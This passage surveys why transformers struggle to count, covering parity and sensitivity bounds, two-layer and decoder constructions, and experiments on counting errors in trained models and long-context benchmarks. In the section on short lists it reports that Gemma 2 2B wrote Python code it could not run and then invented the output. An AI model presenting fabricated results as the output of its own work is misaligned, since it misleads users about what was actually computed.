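where O(l) stands for at most a constant times l. Up to logarithmic factors, the product of heads and units must therefore be at least n for one hidden layer. The zigzag network above shows that a single head can reach this. The margin has to appear in the bound because the replacement network is only approximately equal to the original.

### Average sensitivity

In their 2026 paper on parity, Kozachinskiy and colleagues allow exact numbers and any ReLU readout, as long as the size of the layer stays fixed while n grows. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs.

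Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is n, the highest possible. Flipping a bit changes the majority of three bits only if the vote is two to one and the bit is on the winning side. Six of the eight inputs have such a vote, and each has two such bits, so the average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5. For large odd n, the average sensitivity of majority is about √(2n/π), because only inputs decided by one vote contribute. With 1,001 bits, the average sensitivity is about 25 for majority and 1,001 for parity.

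Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of any function that a fixed layer computes at every length is at most √n times a power of log n. Parity's average sensitivity exceeds this bound for large n, so no fixed layer can compute parity at every length. The bound can't be much lower, because a single head can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is √n up to a constant factor.

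The proof again uses the fact that every coordinate of every head output is a ratio of two affine functions of the bits. The rest of the layer only adds, multiplies and compares, so by Alfred Tarski's theorem on formulas over the real numbers, the layer's answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, each of fixed degree. Flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes one of these signs. Daniel Kane proved that the sign of a fixed-degree polynomial has average sensitivity at most √n times a power of log n, so the layer's average sensitivity is at most a constant times this bound.

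The theorem doesn't give a specific length at which a given layer must fail. The power of log n grows with the degree of the polynomials, and even for small layers the bound could stay above n up to lengths far beyond any practical input. The theorem's advantage is that it covers readouts of any fixed depth without a condition on the margin.

Hsu points out that a sensitivity bound also limits accuracy on typical inputs. If the number of heads and the degree of the readout are fixed, then when the layer computes the parity of n random bits, its share of right answers exceeds its share of wrong ones by at most n^(−1/4) times a power of log n. Its accuracy therefore approaches 50 per cent as the inputs get longer.

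If the number of heads grows with n, a layer can compute parity on most random inputs with far fewer than n heads. Among 1,000 random bits, the number of 1s is between 450 and 550 about 99.9 per cent of the time. A function that matches parity in this range and stays constant outside it changes 100 times, so 100 heads with a linear readout can compute it. This function equals parity on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, but the partial-fraction construction for it would need far more precision than ordinary hardware has. A layer with n − 1 heads can compute parity on every input except the all-1s input, and the alternating-sum argument shows that it can't do better.

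So the number of heads can be larger or smaller than the number of bits exchanged. In the table, each player holds half of the n bits, and the head counts assume a linear readout and unlimited dimension and precision.

| Question | Bits the players exchange | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Is any bit a 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Are more than half of the bits 1s? | about log₂ n | 1 |
| Are exactly k bits 1s (k not 0 or n)? | at most about log₂ n | 2 |
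| Is the number of 1s odd? | 1 | n |
| Is the first half a larger binary number than the second? | n/2 | 1 |
| Are the two halves equal? | n/2 | 2 |
| Do the two halves have a 1 in the same place? | n/2 | at least of order n/log n, at most n/2 |
| Almost any function of n bits | at most n/2 | at least of order 2ⁿ/n², at most 2ⁿ − 1 |

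## What a second layer changes

A single attention layer needs capacity of order V or n, whichever is smaller, to find the count of the most common token. With two layers, each position can first count how often its own token occurs, and the answering position then only has to pick the largest count.

### Counting first, comparing second

In the first layer, every position runs CountAttend with its own token as the query. Copies of that token get the score T, and so does a marker at the start of the input. If the marker has the value 0 and every other token has the value 1, a position whose token occurs c times receives c/(c + 1). For the input a a b b a c c d a, the nine positions receive

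4/5, 4/5, 2/3, 2/3, 4/5, 2/3, 2/3, 1/2, 4/5.

In the second layer, the answering position scores each position by this fraction times a large factor. Nearly all the attention weight falls on the a's, so the head returns about 4/5, and the readout turns this into 4.

Yehudai and colleagues sketch such a solution in the 2026 version of their paper. They don't give its size, but it follows from published constructions. As in CountAttend, the letters' vectors need d of order log V, and T only has to be of order log n. Neighbouring fractions can differ by as little as 1/n², so the numbers need about 2 log₂ n binary places. One head per layer is therefore enough, with d of order log V and p of order log n.

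If the second layer scores the fractions directly, its factor must be about n² log(2n), which is 7.6 million for n = 1,000. If a feed-forward network with about √n hidden units first turns the fractions back into whole counts, a factor of about log(2n), or 7.6, is enough.

When V = 50,000 and n = 750,000, a single layer of GPT-3's size must fail on some input, but two layers can do the task with one head each, about 170 dimensions and 40-bit numbers, or 6,800 bits per position.

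The method also works in a decoder, the kind of transformer behind most language models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first layer produces running counts, which are 1 2 1 2 3 1 2 1 4 in the example. The last copy of each letter still has the full count, so the maximum doesn't change.

### Pairs first, triples second

The inputs that show triple matching to be hard for one layer are easy for two. In those inputs the answering position holds a 0, so a match consists of one of Alice's numbers and one of Bob's that add up to a multiple of M. Sanford and colleagues use the first layer for pair matching and the second to check whether any position has a match. Their version of pair matching lets a number pair with itself, so a 4 held by Alice would match itself when M = 8. The first layer can avoid this by giving Alice's positions a key of zero, so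 that only Bob's numbers can match.

Two attention layers can also solve a variant of triple matching in which the second and third numbers must be neighbours. In the first layer, each position adds its neighbour's number to its own, and the second layer does pair matching with the sums.

Bhattamishra and colleagues give a general way to decide whether enough small conditions hold, where each condition depends on at most k fixed positions. In the first layer, k heads copy the k tokens of a condition to one position, where the feed-forward network checks it. The second layer averages the results. For constant k, the width and precision are of order log n. Equality and disjointness both fit this form with k = 2. To compare the halves of 10111001, the first layer copies each of the first four bits to the position four places later, where the feed-forward network compares it with the bit already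 there. The two bits differ only at position 7, so the second layer returns 1/8 instead of the 0 it would return for equal halves.

### Parity as the label of one position

Parity doesn't split into small conditions, and a single layer of fixed size can't compute it at every length. Deeper transformers of fixed size can, by a different method. Suppose each position has the label +1 if its number is even and −1 if it is odd. If the input contains k ones, the label of position k gives the parity, so the task is to find position k. For example, 1011 contains three ones and position 3 has the label −1, so the parity is odd.

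David Chiang and Peter Cholak did this with two layers in 2022. The first layer gives every position the share k/n. Position i also carries i/n, so it can check whether the two are equal, and the second layer reads the label of the position where they are. However, every position's encoding changes with the input length because it includes i/n.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, remove this dependence with a third layer. Their first layer gives every position the number log n. Position i carries i log i − (i − 1) log(i − 1), and the average of the first n of these numbers is exactly log n. The second layer uses log n to give each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of α/n, where α = 1/100. The share of the weight that falls on the ones is

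γ = 1/(1 + α/k − α/n) ≈ 1 − α/k + α/n.

The two unknowns form a ratio in k/n, and a ReLU network of fixed size can't multiply by n to separate them. They appear in separate terms in γ, apart from small corrections, so each position can subtract the part that depends on n, compare α/k with its own α/i, and compute a score that is highest exactly when i = k. The third layer multiplies these scores by a large number f(n), which brings the average of the labels close to +1 or −1. Inputs without any ones need a separate check.

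In their 2026 paper on parity, Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this construction. It doesn't work in a decoder, where k isn't available to early positions, and it gives no bound on the numbers that the positions must hold. The second weakness is easy to repair, because the inequalities in the 2025 proof show that the right position leads by at least 0.005/n², so f(n) only has to be of order n² log n.

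Their own construction works in a decoder and takes four layers. Only the last position has to know k, and it must give position k a much higher score than its neighbours. This requires the product of a power of n and a function of γ, which a fixed ReLU network can't compute exactly, so they use attention to multiply. If position i has the weight i^γ, the average of i¹⁰ over all positions is

(1^(γ+10) + … + n^(γ+10)) / (1^γ + … + n^γ) ≈ n¹⁰ · (γ + 1)/(γ + 11).

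The construction works only if 1s make up a small part of the input, so an additional first layer spreads them over several strings. The last layer then combines the parities of these strings.

The numbers in this construction grow only polynomially with n, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues say makes it possible to implement at practical lengths. Precision may still be a problem, because the winning score can lead by only about one part in n³. At n = 1,000, resolving that lead takes about 30 significant bits even without the constants, more than a 32-bit floating-point number has.

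### Why the two-player argument stops at one layer

To simulate one layer, Alice and Bob only need the head outputs at a single position. But the second layer averages over the first layer's outputs at all n positions, and most of these depend on tokens from both halves. In the most frequent element task, for example, the fraction computed at a position where Alice has a b also depends on how many b's Bob has. Computing all these outputs would take about n times Hdp bits, more than it takes to send the whole input.

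Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that no cleverer protocol of this kind exists. However n bits are split equally between Alice and Bob, some two-layer transformer with width and precision of order log n checks whether their halves are equal. This check requires n/2 bits of communication, so a protocol that could simulate every two-layer transformer would need at least about Hdp · n/(log n)² bits.

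The width of those transformers grows slowly with the input. If a decoder instead has fixed weights, rounds every vector to a fixed number of bits, and uses position information that repeats periodically, two players can simulate it with little communication at any depth. At each layer, a position's vector then has one of at most K possible values, where K doesn't depend on n. Alice holds the first half of the input, so none of her vectors depend on Bob's tokens. For each layer, she tells him how many of her positions have each value, and he can then compute every average exactly. This takes about K log₂ n bits per layer.

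In 2024, Xinting Huang, Michael Hahn and their co-authors used a bound of order log n to study which tasks transformers can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones. A decoder of this fixed kind can't check at every length whether the two halves of its input are equal, however many layers it has. But K can be as large as 2^b, where b is the number of bits in a vector, so the bound isn't useful once width and precision are of order log n.

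### Chains of look-ups in a decoder

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove size limits for deeper decoders without unproven assumptions. In the simplest case with more than one layer, the input is a table z₂, a table z₁, a starting value z₀ and a query w, in that order, and the answer is z₂(w, z₁(z₀)). Three layers can solve the task if the last token retrieves z₀, then the entry of z₁ at z₀, and finally the entry of z₂.

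Without w there would be a shortcut, because the tokens of z₁ come after z₂ and each could use the first layer to look up where its own entry leads. But w comes after z₁, so these tokens can't see it, and each would have to store the results for every possible w, which is more than a small vector can hold. Chen and colleagues prove that two layers fail unless their capacity grows like a power of n.

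In their communication model, each player holds one part of the input, and there is one round for each layer. In every round, each player questions the players whose parts come earlier, and they reply with at most 2Hdp bits for each token the questioner holds. The earlier players then forget the questions, just as early positions in a decoder never receive information from later ones. Only the later players accumulate knowledge, and they receive the shortest replies because they have the shortest inputs. The proof constructs, round by round, a large collection of tables that the later players cannot tell apart.

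For a longer chain with L tables, L layers fail if Hdp is at most n to the power of 1/2⁴ᴸ, while L + 1 layers need only a size that is polynomial in log n. This holds for depths up to about log log n. With L = 2 the exponent is only 1/256, so for a million tokens the theorem requires a capacity of just over 1 bit. It would require 1,000 bits only at 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The result describes how size must grow with n, but it does not limit any real model.

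It also depends on the one-way flow of information. If all positions can attend to each other, the number of layers needs to grow only like log L. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar limit for transformers without this restriction would imply major new lower bounds for threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that compare weighted sums with thresholds.

### Layers as rounds of parallel computation

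*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares transformers with massively parallel computation, a standard model of large computing clusters. The input is spread over many machines, each with a memory of s words, far smaller than the input. In each round, every machine can compute anything from the contents of its memory, then send and receive at most s words. The transformer model likewise limits communication but not local computation.

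A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds. Each position simulates one machine, and attention delivers the messages by sparse averaging. Averaging mixes the messages that arrive at a position, so each sender writes copies of its message in several places so that the receiver can recover it even if some copies collide. The construction needs d of order s⁴ log n, so it is interesting only if s is well below the fourth root of n, because with n dimensions a single position could hold the whole input.

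Transformers with width nᵉ, for any small e, can find the connected components of a graph. The number of layers they need grows like the logarithm of the largest distance between connected nodes.

The simulation also works in the other direction, since a number of rounds proportional to L can simulate L layers. Lower bounds for clusters therefore become lower bounds for transformers, but the important one is a conjecture. It concerns distinguishing a single cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so small neighbourhoods look the same. If each node stores a pointer to the farthest node it has reached, and in every round replaces it with that node's own pointer, its reach doubles each time, and 20 rounds cover a cycle of a million nodes. The conjecture is that every method with so little memory per machine needs at least order log n rounds.

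If it is true, small transformers need depth of order log n for connectivity. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* extends this conditional result to a class of equivalent graph tasks, and to transformers that receive extra blank tokens as working space. These tokens may lengthen the input to any fixed power of n.

Doubling also speeds up repeated look-ups in a single list. Sanford and colleagues show that a chain of k look-ups needs depth of order log k, and transformers they trained on the task had the same threshold. A single layer with a linear readout needs at least k heads for such a chain. In the task of Chen and colleagues, the late query w prevents doubling, so each additional table requires another layer.

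### Triple matching at greater depth

Sanford and colleagues (2023) conjecture that triple matching stays hard at any depth. Specifically, they conjecture that with D layers, HdpD must grow at least as fast as some power of n.

They support it with a heuristic argument. Half of the time, the input consists of random numbers modulo n⁴, which almost never contain a match. The other half, it is a random list with one matching triple planted at random positions. The argument assumes that each layer gives a position information about at most Hdp more input numbers, and that these are chosen independently of the planted triple until some position has information about two of its members. The chance that any position gets information about two members is then at most 3(e·HdpD)²/n, where e ≈ 2.718. If HdpD is well below √n, the transformer probably misses the triple.

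The assumption about learning is the weak point, because a short vector can depend on every input number, as an average does. Even if the argument is right, the limit affects large models only on extremely long inputs. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the estimate falls below 10 per cent only when the input reaches about 8 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

Sanford and colleagues also give an upper bound, using a network with one head per layer that goes through all pairs of positions and tests a few in each layer. This takes dD of order n². Pair matching reduces the requirement to order n. One head broadcasts the number at position j to all positions, and each position adds it to its own number. In the next layer, another head searches the whole list for a number that cancels the sum. Repeating this for every j takes about n layers with two heads each and a constant d. A single layer with d = n has the same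 total and can also solve the problem, by bringing the whole input to one position. Order n is still far above the heuristic lower limit of √n.

*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports an experiment on a yes-or-no version of the task, with 16 numbers modulo 64 and models of about 1,000 parameters each. As training data and depth increased, standard attention consistently lagged behind two methods that combine three positions at a time. The conjecture has no bearing on this result because the lists were so short.

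### Do crowded embeddings limit deep networks?

Yehudai and colleagues use a different argument for limits that hold at any depth. They bound the Lipschitz constant using the crowding of V embeddings in d dimensions, and conclude that when V exceeds d, the weights must grow polynomially with V, which makes exact counting practically unlearnable.

The bounds don't support such a strong conclusion. The vocabulary enters them only through the factor V^(1/d) − 1. For V = 512 and d = 64, one of the settings in Yehudai and colleagues' experiments, this factor is only 0.10, and doubling V raises V^(1/d) by about 1 per cent. The vocabulary would strengthen the bound only if d were below log₂ V, which is 9 here. Yehudai and colleagues remark that V^(1/d) approaches 1 as V grows, but it increases with V and approaches 1 as d grows.

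For the most frequent element task, the bound also grows like √n, but not because the embeddings are crowded. Even if they are all perpendicular and have length R, as in the histogram, the Lipschitz constant must be at least √n/(2R). With R = 1 and a million tokens, that is 500, which is modest for a network whose output ranges up to a million.

The corresponding theorem for query count has a more serious problem. It gives a lower bound on the counting error that depends on the sizes of the value matrices and the feed-forward networks, but it puts no limit on the query and key matrices. The proof compares n + 1 copies of a letter a with n copies of a different letter b followed by a, and treats the attention weights as uniform on both inputs. But in the second input the last token differs from all the others, so a head with large enough scores can put almost all of its weight on that token,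 however close the two embeddings are.

CountAttend with V letters on a circle is a counterexample to the theorem. As V grows, only the match score T has to grow, while the values and the readout stay the same and the count remains exact. Under the theorem, the error would grow towards n/2. The theorem can hold only if the query and key weights are bounded too.

### One layer that writes out its steps

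A language model can also gain depth by using the same layers repeatedly. It appends each token it produces to the input and reads the longer input to produce the next one. When the model writes intermediate results before its answer, that text is called a chain of thought. Chen and colleagues note that one small layer can follow their chain of L tables in L written steps, although L layers without written steps cannot.

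The two-player simulation still works when a single layer generates tokens one at a time, though it doesn't work for a second layer. Both players know every token written so far, and only the newest position needs an output at each step. The players simulate the layer for that position, and Bob tells Alice the next token. With W possible tokens, each step uses H(d + 2)p + log₂ W bits, and the total over all steps must be at least the communication complexity of the task.

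In the example with 50,000 letters and 750,000 tokens, finding the most frequent element requires at least 199,980 bits of communication. A layer with one head, 170 dimensions and 40-bit numbers therefore needs at least 29 steps, and about 300 are enough. At each step, the head attends to one block of 169 letters and retrieves their counts, and the layer outputs the next block's number and the highest count so far. Adding a second layer makes these steps unnecessary.

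In a one-layer transformer with hard attention, each head puts all of its weight on the position with the highest score. Pablo Barceló, Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer proved in 2025 that the minimum number of steps such a transformer needs to compute a yes-or-no function equals the function's rank, a measure that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler introduced for decision trees in 1989.

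A decision tree computes a function by reading one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next. A tree that reads no bits has rank 0. If the two subtrees below the first bit read have different ranks, the tree's rank is the higher of the two. If both have rank r, the tree has rank r + 1. The rank of a function is the lowest rank of any tree that computes it.

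The rank is enough because one step can reduce a tree of rank r to a tree of rank at most r − 1. Below every question, at least one branch has a rank lower than r. Always following the other branch, starting at the top, gives a fixed list of questions. The head gives the highest score to the first bit on this list whose value leads into a lower-ranked branch. A single step finds that bit, and the computation continues in that branch.

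The OR of n bits has rank 1, because a decision tree can read the bits one at a time and stop at the first 1. Parity has rank n, because its value is unknown until the last bit is read. For odd n, the majority of n bits has rank (n + 1)/2, because every tree must read at least that many bits before it can stop. A softmax head needs only one step to compute majority.

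## Counting in trained models

A lower bound on model size can explain a trained model's counting errors only if the model is smaller than that bound. Most counting experiments use much larger models, so those models' errors need another explanation, such as too little training, the way a tokeniser splits the text, or inputs longer than those in the training data.

### Small transformers trained to count

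Yehudai and colleagues found in 2024 that the largest vocabulary their models could handle grew roughly in proportion to d. Each input was ten times as long as the vocabulary, so the experiment can't show whether vocabulary size or input length caused the errors. It also can't test the theorem on the most frequent element task, because the theorem covers only one-layer models and these had two layers.

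For the 2026 version, they varied vocabulary size and input length separately, training small decoders on query count with d = 16, 32 and 64, input lengths from 50 to 200 and vocabularies from 16 to 512, with five random seeds per setting. They drew the tokens uniformly and made sure the query occurred at least once. Counts are then smaller for larger vocabularies, so they divided the average error by the expected count, n/V + 1.

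The abstract describes a sharp change, but the curves show performance declining steadily as the vocabulary grows, with no jump at d = V. This also fits the theory of query count, which has no threshold there.

Some of the decline may come from the error measure. At n = 200, a model that ignores its input and always gives the median count for its setting has an error of about 20 per cent of the expected count for V = 16, 33 per cent for V = 64 and 39 per cent for V = 256, because small counts vary more in relative terms. At n = 50 and V = 512, the correct answer is 1 for about 91 per cent of inputs, so a model that always answers 1 has an error of only 9 per cent. Curves across vocabulary sizes are hard to interpret without this baseline.

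The models also failed on vocabularies and lengths outside the training range. They failed on new vocabulary because a standard transformer learns a separate vector for each token, so a token that never occurs in training keeps its random initial vector. Yehudai and colleagues tried two alternatives, fixed random vectors and a representation of each token by its value as a number. With either one, the error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew beyond the training range. The counts shrink as the vocabulary grows, which makes a flat absolute error weaker evidence than it seems, but the failure of the standard models clearly comes from training and not from the size of the layer. Longer inputs raise a similar problem, since these models also learn a separate vector for each position.

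Training probably also explains why the 2026 models barely beat guessing on the most frequent element task. With V = 16 and d = 64, each letter could have had its own coordinate. Yehudai and colleagues think the architecture is poorly suited to comparing many counts exactly. But their 2024 models learned the same task with two layers, while the 2026 models had three. Both sets of models trained on about 1.5 million sequences, in 100,000 small updates in 2024 and 3,000 large ones in 2026. The 2026 inputs may also have encouraged guessing. When 50 tokens come from 16 letters, the top count is between 5 and 8 about nine times out of ten, so a model that always gives the same answer is rarely far off.

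### How training divides the work

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head to see which of the two counting strategies they learn. Each input had ten tokens drawn from 32 letters. They varied d and the number of hidden units in the feed-forward network, trying 14 values between 1 and 128 for each, and trained every combination five times. They sampled inputs so that all counts were about equally common, which meant a model that always gave the same answer would do badly.

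The result depended on whether the input began with a special token. With that token, softmax models came close to 100 per cent accuracy once d exceeded 32, even with very few hidden units. One model with d = 45 and two hidden units reached 99.9 per cent. Its attention weight on the special token varied with the number of times the current letter occurred, and the feed-forward network's answer changed with that weight. The model therefore counted mostly through attention, which is called relation-based counting.

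Without the special token, softmax models came close to 100 per cent accuracy only when both d and the number of hidden units were at least about 32. To see what these models had learned, Behrens and colleagues fed the feed-forward network artificial mixtures of letter vectors. Its answer depended mainly on how much of the mixture came from the letter at the current position, and only weakly on the other letters. The network had effectively stored the whole alphabet, as inventory-based counting requires.

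These experiments largely confirm the constructions, but they contradict the idea of a threshold at d = V. The nearly perfect softmax models with the fewest parameters had close to the 8 dimensions that the binary-code construction needs for 32 letters.

Training never found the known solution with d = 4, perhaps because it requires very precise numbers. With inputs of 30 tokens and the same amount of training, accuracy was lower even at sizes where exact solutions exist. Adding a second layer changed little, except near the boundary between sizes that worked and sizes that didn't.

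### Long inputs and the last position

A language model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so that vector has to contain all the information the prediction needs. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied how this vector changes as inputs get longer. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token, so that the correct count of that token differs by one. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the length grows, whatever the number of layers, because one more token among n changes the softmax weights very little. Once the difference between the vectors is smaller than the rounding error, the model must give both inputs the same answer.

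CountAttend uses reciprocals, which rounding can make indistinguishable even at fairly small counts. Many language models compute in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. In bf16, 1/k and 1/(k + 1) stay distinct up to counts of about 180, but the reciprocals of some larger neighbouring counts round to the same number.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, Google's open model. When they asked it to count the 1s in a run of about 50, adding another 1 changed the last layer's vectors by little more than the rounding error. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly as the sequence grew. This illustrates their theorem, which concerns a fixed set of weights, whereas the capacity limits apply to the best possible weights for each length. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) relates this collapse to over-squashing,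 the loss of information when a graph neural network compresses signals from more and more nodes into one vector of fixed size.

The same 2024 paper reports tests of Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a sequence of ones ending in a zero, the model began to wrongly answer "one" once the sequence was about 300 digits long. On four counting tasks, including adding up a row of ones and counting a word in a sentence, its errors grew quickly with length, even with a prompt to work step by step. For sums of about 100 ones or more, its most common answer was 100.

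Rounding can't explain why the model preferred 100. Barbero and colleagues suspect that it estimated the quantity instead of counting, and a common round number is a natural guess for a model trained on human text. Tokenisation further complicates the explanation, because a tokeniser may merge several ones into a single token. In Gemma 7B, adding a comma after every third digit kept the final vectors of different inputs apart.

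### Short lists

Language models have also failed on inputs too short for any size limit to apply. For the 2026 version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues gave arrays of numbers to four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Phi 3.5 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, and the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each array had 5 to 30 entries and contained 2, 4 or 8 different tokens. The models had to give the number of times one token occurred, as a single number and without intermediate steps. Their errors grew with the length of the array.

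Each position in these models has thousands of dimensions, more than enough for even a plain histogram of 8 tokens, so a vocabulary bound can't explain the failures. The test is also small, with ten arrays for each combination of vocabulary and length, so the averages are noisy.

The 2024 version had a different test, in which Gemini 1.5 counted tokens in arrays whose vocabulary grew while the expected count of each token stayed at ten. As a control, Yehudai and colleagues used arrays of the same length with only two different tokens and the same expected count for the queried token. The errors were larger with the larger vocabularies, so length alone did not cause them. This is evidence that having more distinct tokens makes counting harder for a trained model, but no theorem predicts the effect at such small vocabularies.

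Gemma 2 2B's errors still grew with array length when it wrote out its steps. For longer arrays, it often wrote a short Python program and, unable to run it, made up the output. In other cases it went through the array item by item and lost its place. Given an array of 20 numbers with six 2s, it listed one 2 that wasn't there and answered 7.

Behrens and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two somewhat larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each list had ten items drawn from 12 letters, animals or months. Counts above five were rarely right. The models did better when the prompt named the item to count than when it gave the item's position. Given a position, they mostly answered 3. Accuracy also varied with the type of item, although the type makes no difference to the count. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports the same dependence across lists that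 differ only in what the model has to count.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven open models count the items in a list. Each model saw the same 1,300 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30 per cent for OLMo 2 32B to 86 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B.

Several Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number when the list length was odd, while Llama 3.1 70B tended to undercount. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right on one set of ten-item lists but right 5 per cent of the time with eleven items. When Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the first digit of the answer 11, the model gave 2 a probability of 89 per cent as the next digit and the correct digit, 1, a probability of 11 per cent.

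When a model miscounted, its internal vectors usually still contained the correct count. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a linear readout on the vectors at the answering position. On the inputs that a model got wrong, the readout found the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent when they shuffled the training labels. Attention had evidently brought the count to that position, so these errors arose in the last steps, between the vector and the printed number. The readout worked only within the range of counts it was trained on, which suggests that the models don't represent length on a scale that extends indefinitely.

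These errors have no single remedy. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late feed-forward layer by −0.5, which corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only about 6 per cent in Gemma 2 27B. Over odd and even lengths together, the change corrected 84 of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers and made 182 correct answers wrong. The preference for even numbers was already present in the Qwen models before instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, and grew stronger afterwards.

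Tokenisation is not the cause here. Lists of random strings contained about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words, yet all seven models did 7 to 24 percentage points better on the random strings. Tokenisation does strongly affect how well a model counts letters inside a word, such as the r's in "strawberry", when the model receives the word in a few pieces rather than letter by letter.

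Newer small models mostly count short lists correctly. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20 with 78 per cent accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96 per cent at 4 billion and 100 per cent at 9 billion. This is easier than counting the copies of one token, but the older models' failures on such lists can't be due to a limit of the architecture, since models of the same kind and similar size now succeed.

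### Counting in long documents

Counting is harder when the relevant items are scattered through a long text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid between 1 and 20 short records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. They compared twelve groups of open models with and without a chain of thought.

Without written steps, accuracy fell quickly as the number of records grew, even in short passages. At 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy was 100 per cent for three records, 30 per cent for ten and 0 per cent for twenty. Averaged over all counts and lengths, written steps raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy still fell in longer passages. With five records, Ministral 3 8B's accuracy fell from 97 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 70 per cent at 20,000 with written steps, and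 from 73 to 17 per cent without them.

Shan and colleagues traced the errors to how the models collect the records. Capacity is not the problem, because a count up to 20 fits into five bits. When Qwen3-8B answers directly, some of its heads spread their attention over all the records, much as a head in CountAttend spreads its weight over all copies of a letter. Disabling 32 of these heads changed the answer by 55 per cent of the true count on average, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed it by 4 per cent.

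The vector at each record contains a rough running count, like the one in the two-layer construction for a decoder. As the count grows, the average vectors for neighbouring counts move closer together, and noise in individual vectors makes the counts harder to tell apart. A simple classifier identified the running count from these vectors only 46 per cent of the time. When the model instead wrote the records out one by one, the same kind of classifier, applied to the vectors at the written items, was right 98 per cent of the time. At each step, some heads attended mainly to the next record.

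Written steps replace one imprecise count with many small retrievals, each of which can fail. If each retrieval fails independently with probability γ, the model finds all N records with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ, which is 67 per cent for γ = 2 per cent and N = 20. Longer passages make each retrieval less reliable, and this effect compounds with the number of steps. In line with this account, small transformers that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch also developed both ways of retrieving records, depending on whether the training data included written steps.

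*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests stronger models on harder versions of this task, in which a model must classify many items and then combine the results. Half of the benchmark consists of lists of short, unlabeled texts, such as news headlines or text messages. A question may ask how many texts belong to a category, or which category is the most common. Numerical answers receive partial credit, which shrinks by a quarter for each unit of error.

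The table gives average scores out of 100 on this half of the benchmark, for inputs of three lengths.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are the newest closed models in these results, and later models have replaced both. The scores are for systems from late 2025 and earlier, and current models may do much better.

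Finding the most common category is a most frequent element task with a vocabulary of only 2 to 10 categories per list. Ten exact counts over 100,000 labelled texts take only 170 bits, so size limits do not explain the falling scores. Misclassification explains only a small part of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to every text, scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. The main difficulty was finding the relevant items and adding them up.

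Longer reasoning did not reliably help. With GPT-5-nano, a small model, a higher reasoning-effort setting improved scores only for inputs up to about 64,000 tokens. Some models reached their output limit because they tried to write a label for every item. With 256,000-token inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit without returning an answer on 64 per cent of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5 because it often declined to answer. At that length, it attempted 32 per cent of the questions and got 53 per cent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 45 per cent of those right. These failures come from how the models use their steps, and better training or larger output limits could change them.

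Code removes the need to count inside the network, but the model still has to give the program the right data. Bertsch and colleagues tested this on the other half of the benchmark, which uses transcripts of long Dungeons & Dragons games and asks, for example, how many dice rolls occurred. They gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and the ability to run code, with up to five steps. With one transcript, it scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the text directly, and with two transcripts it scored 18 points lower. Bertsch and colleagues attribute the difficulty to interruptions and several topics being discussed at once. The lists of short texts should be easier with code, because a program could have a model label each text separately and then count the labels.
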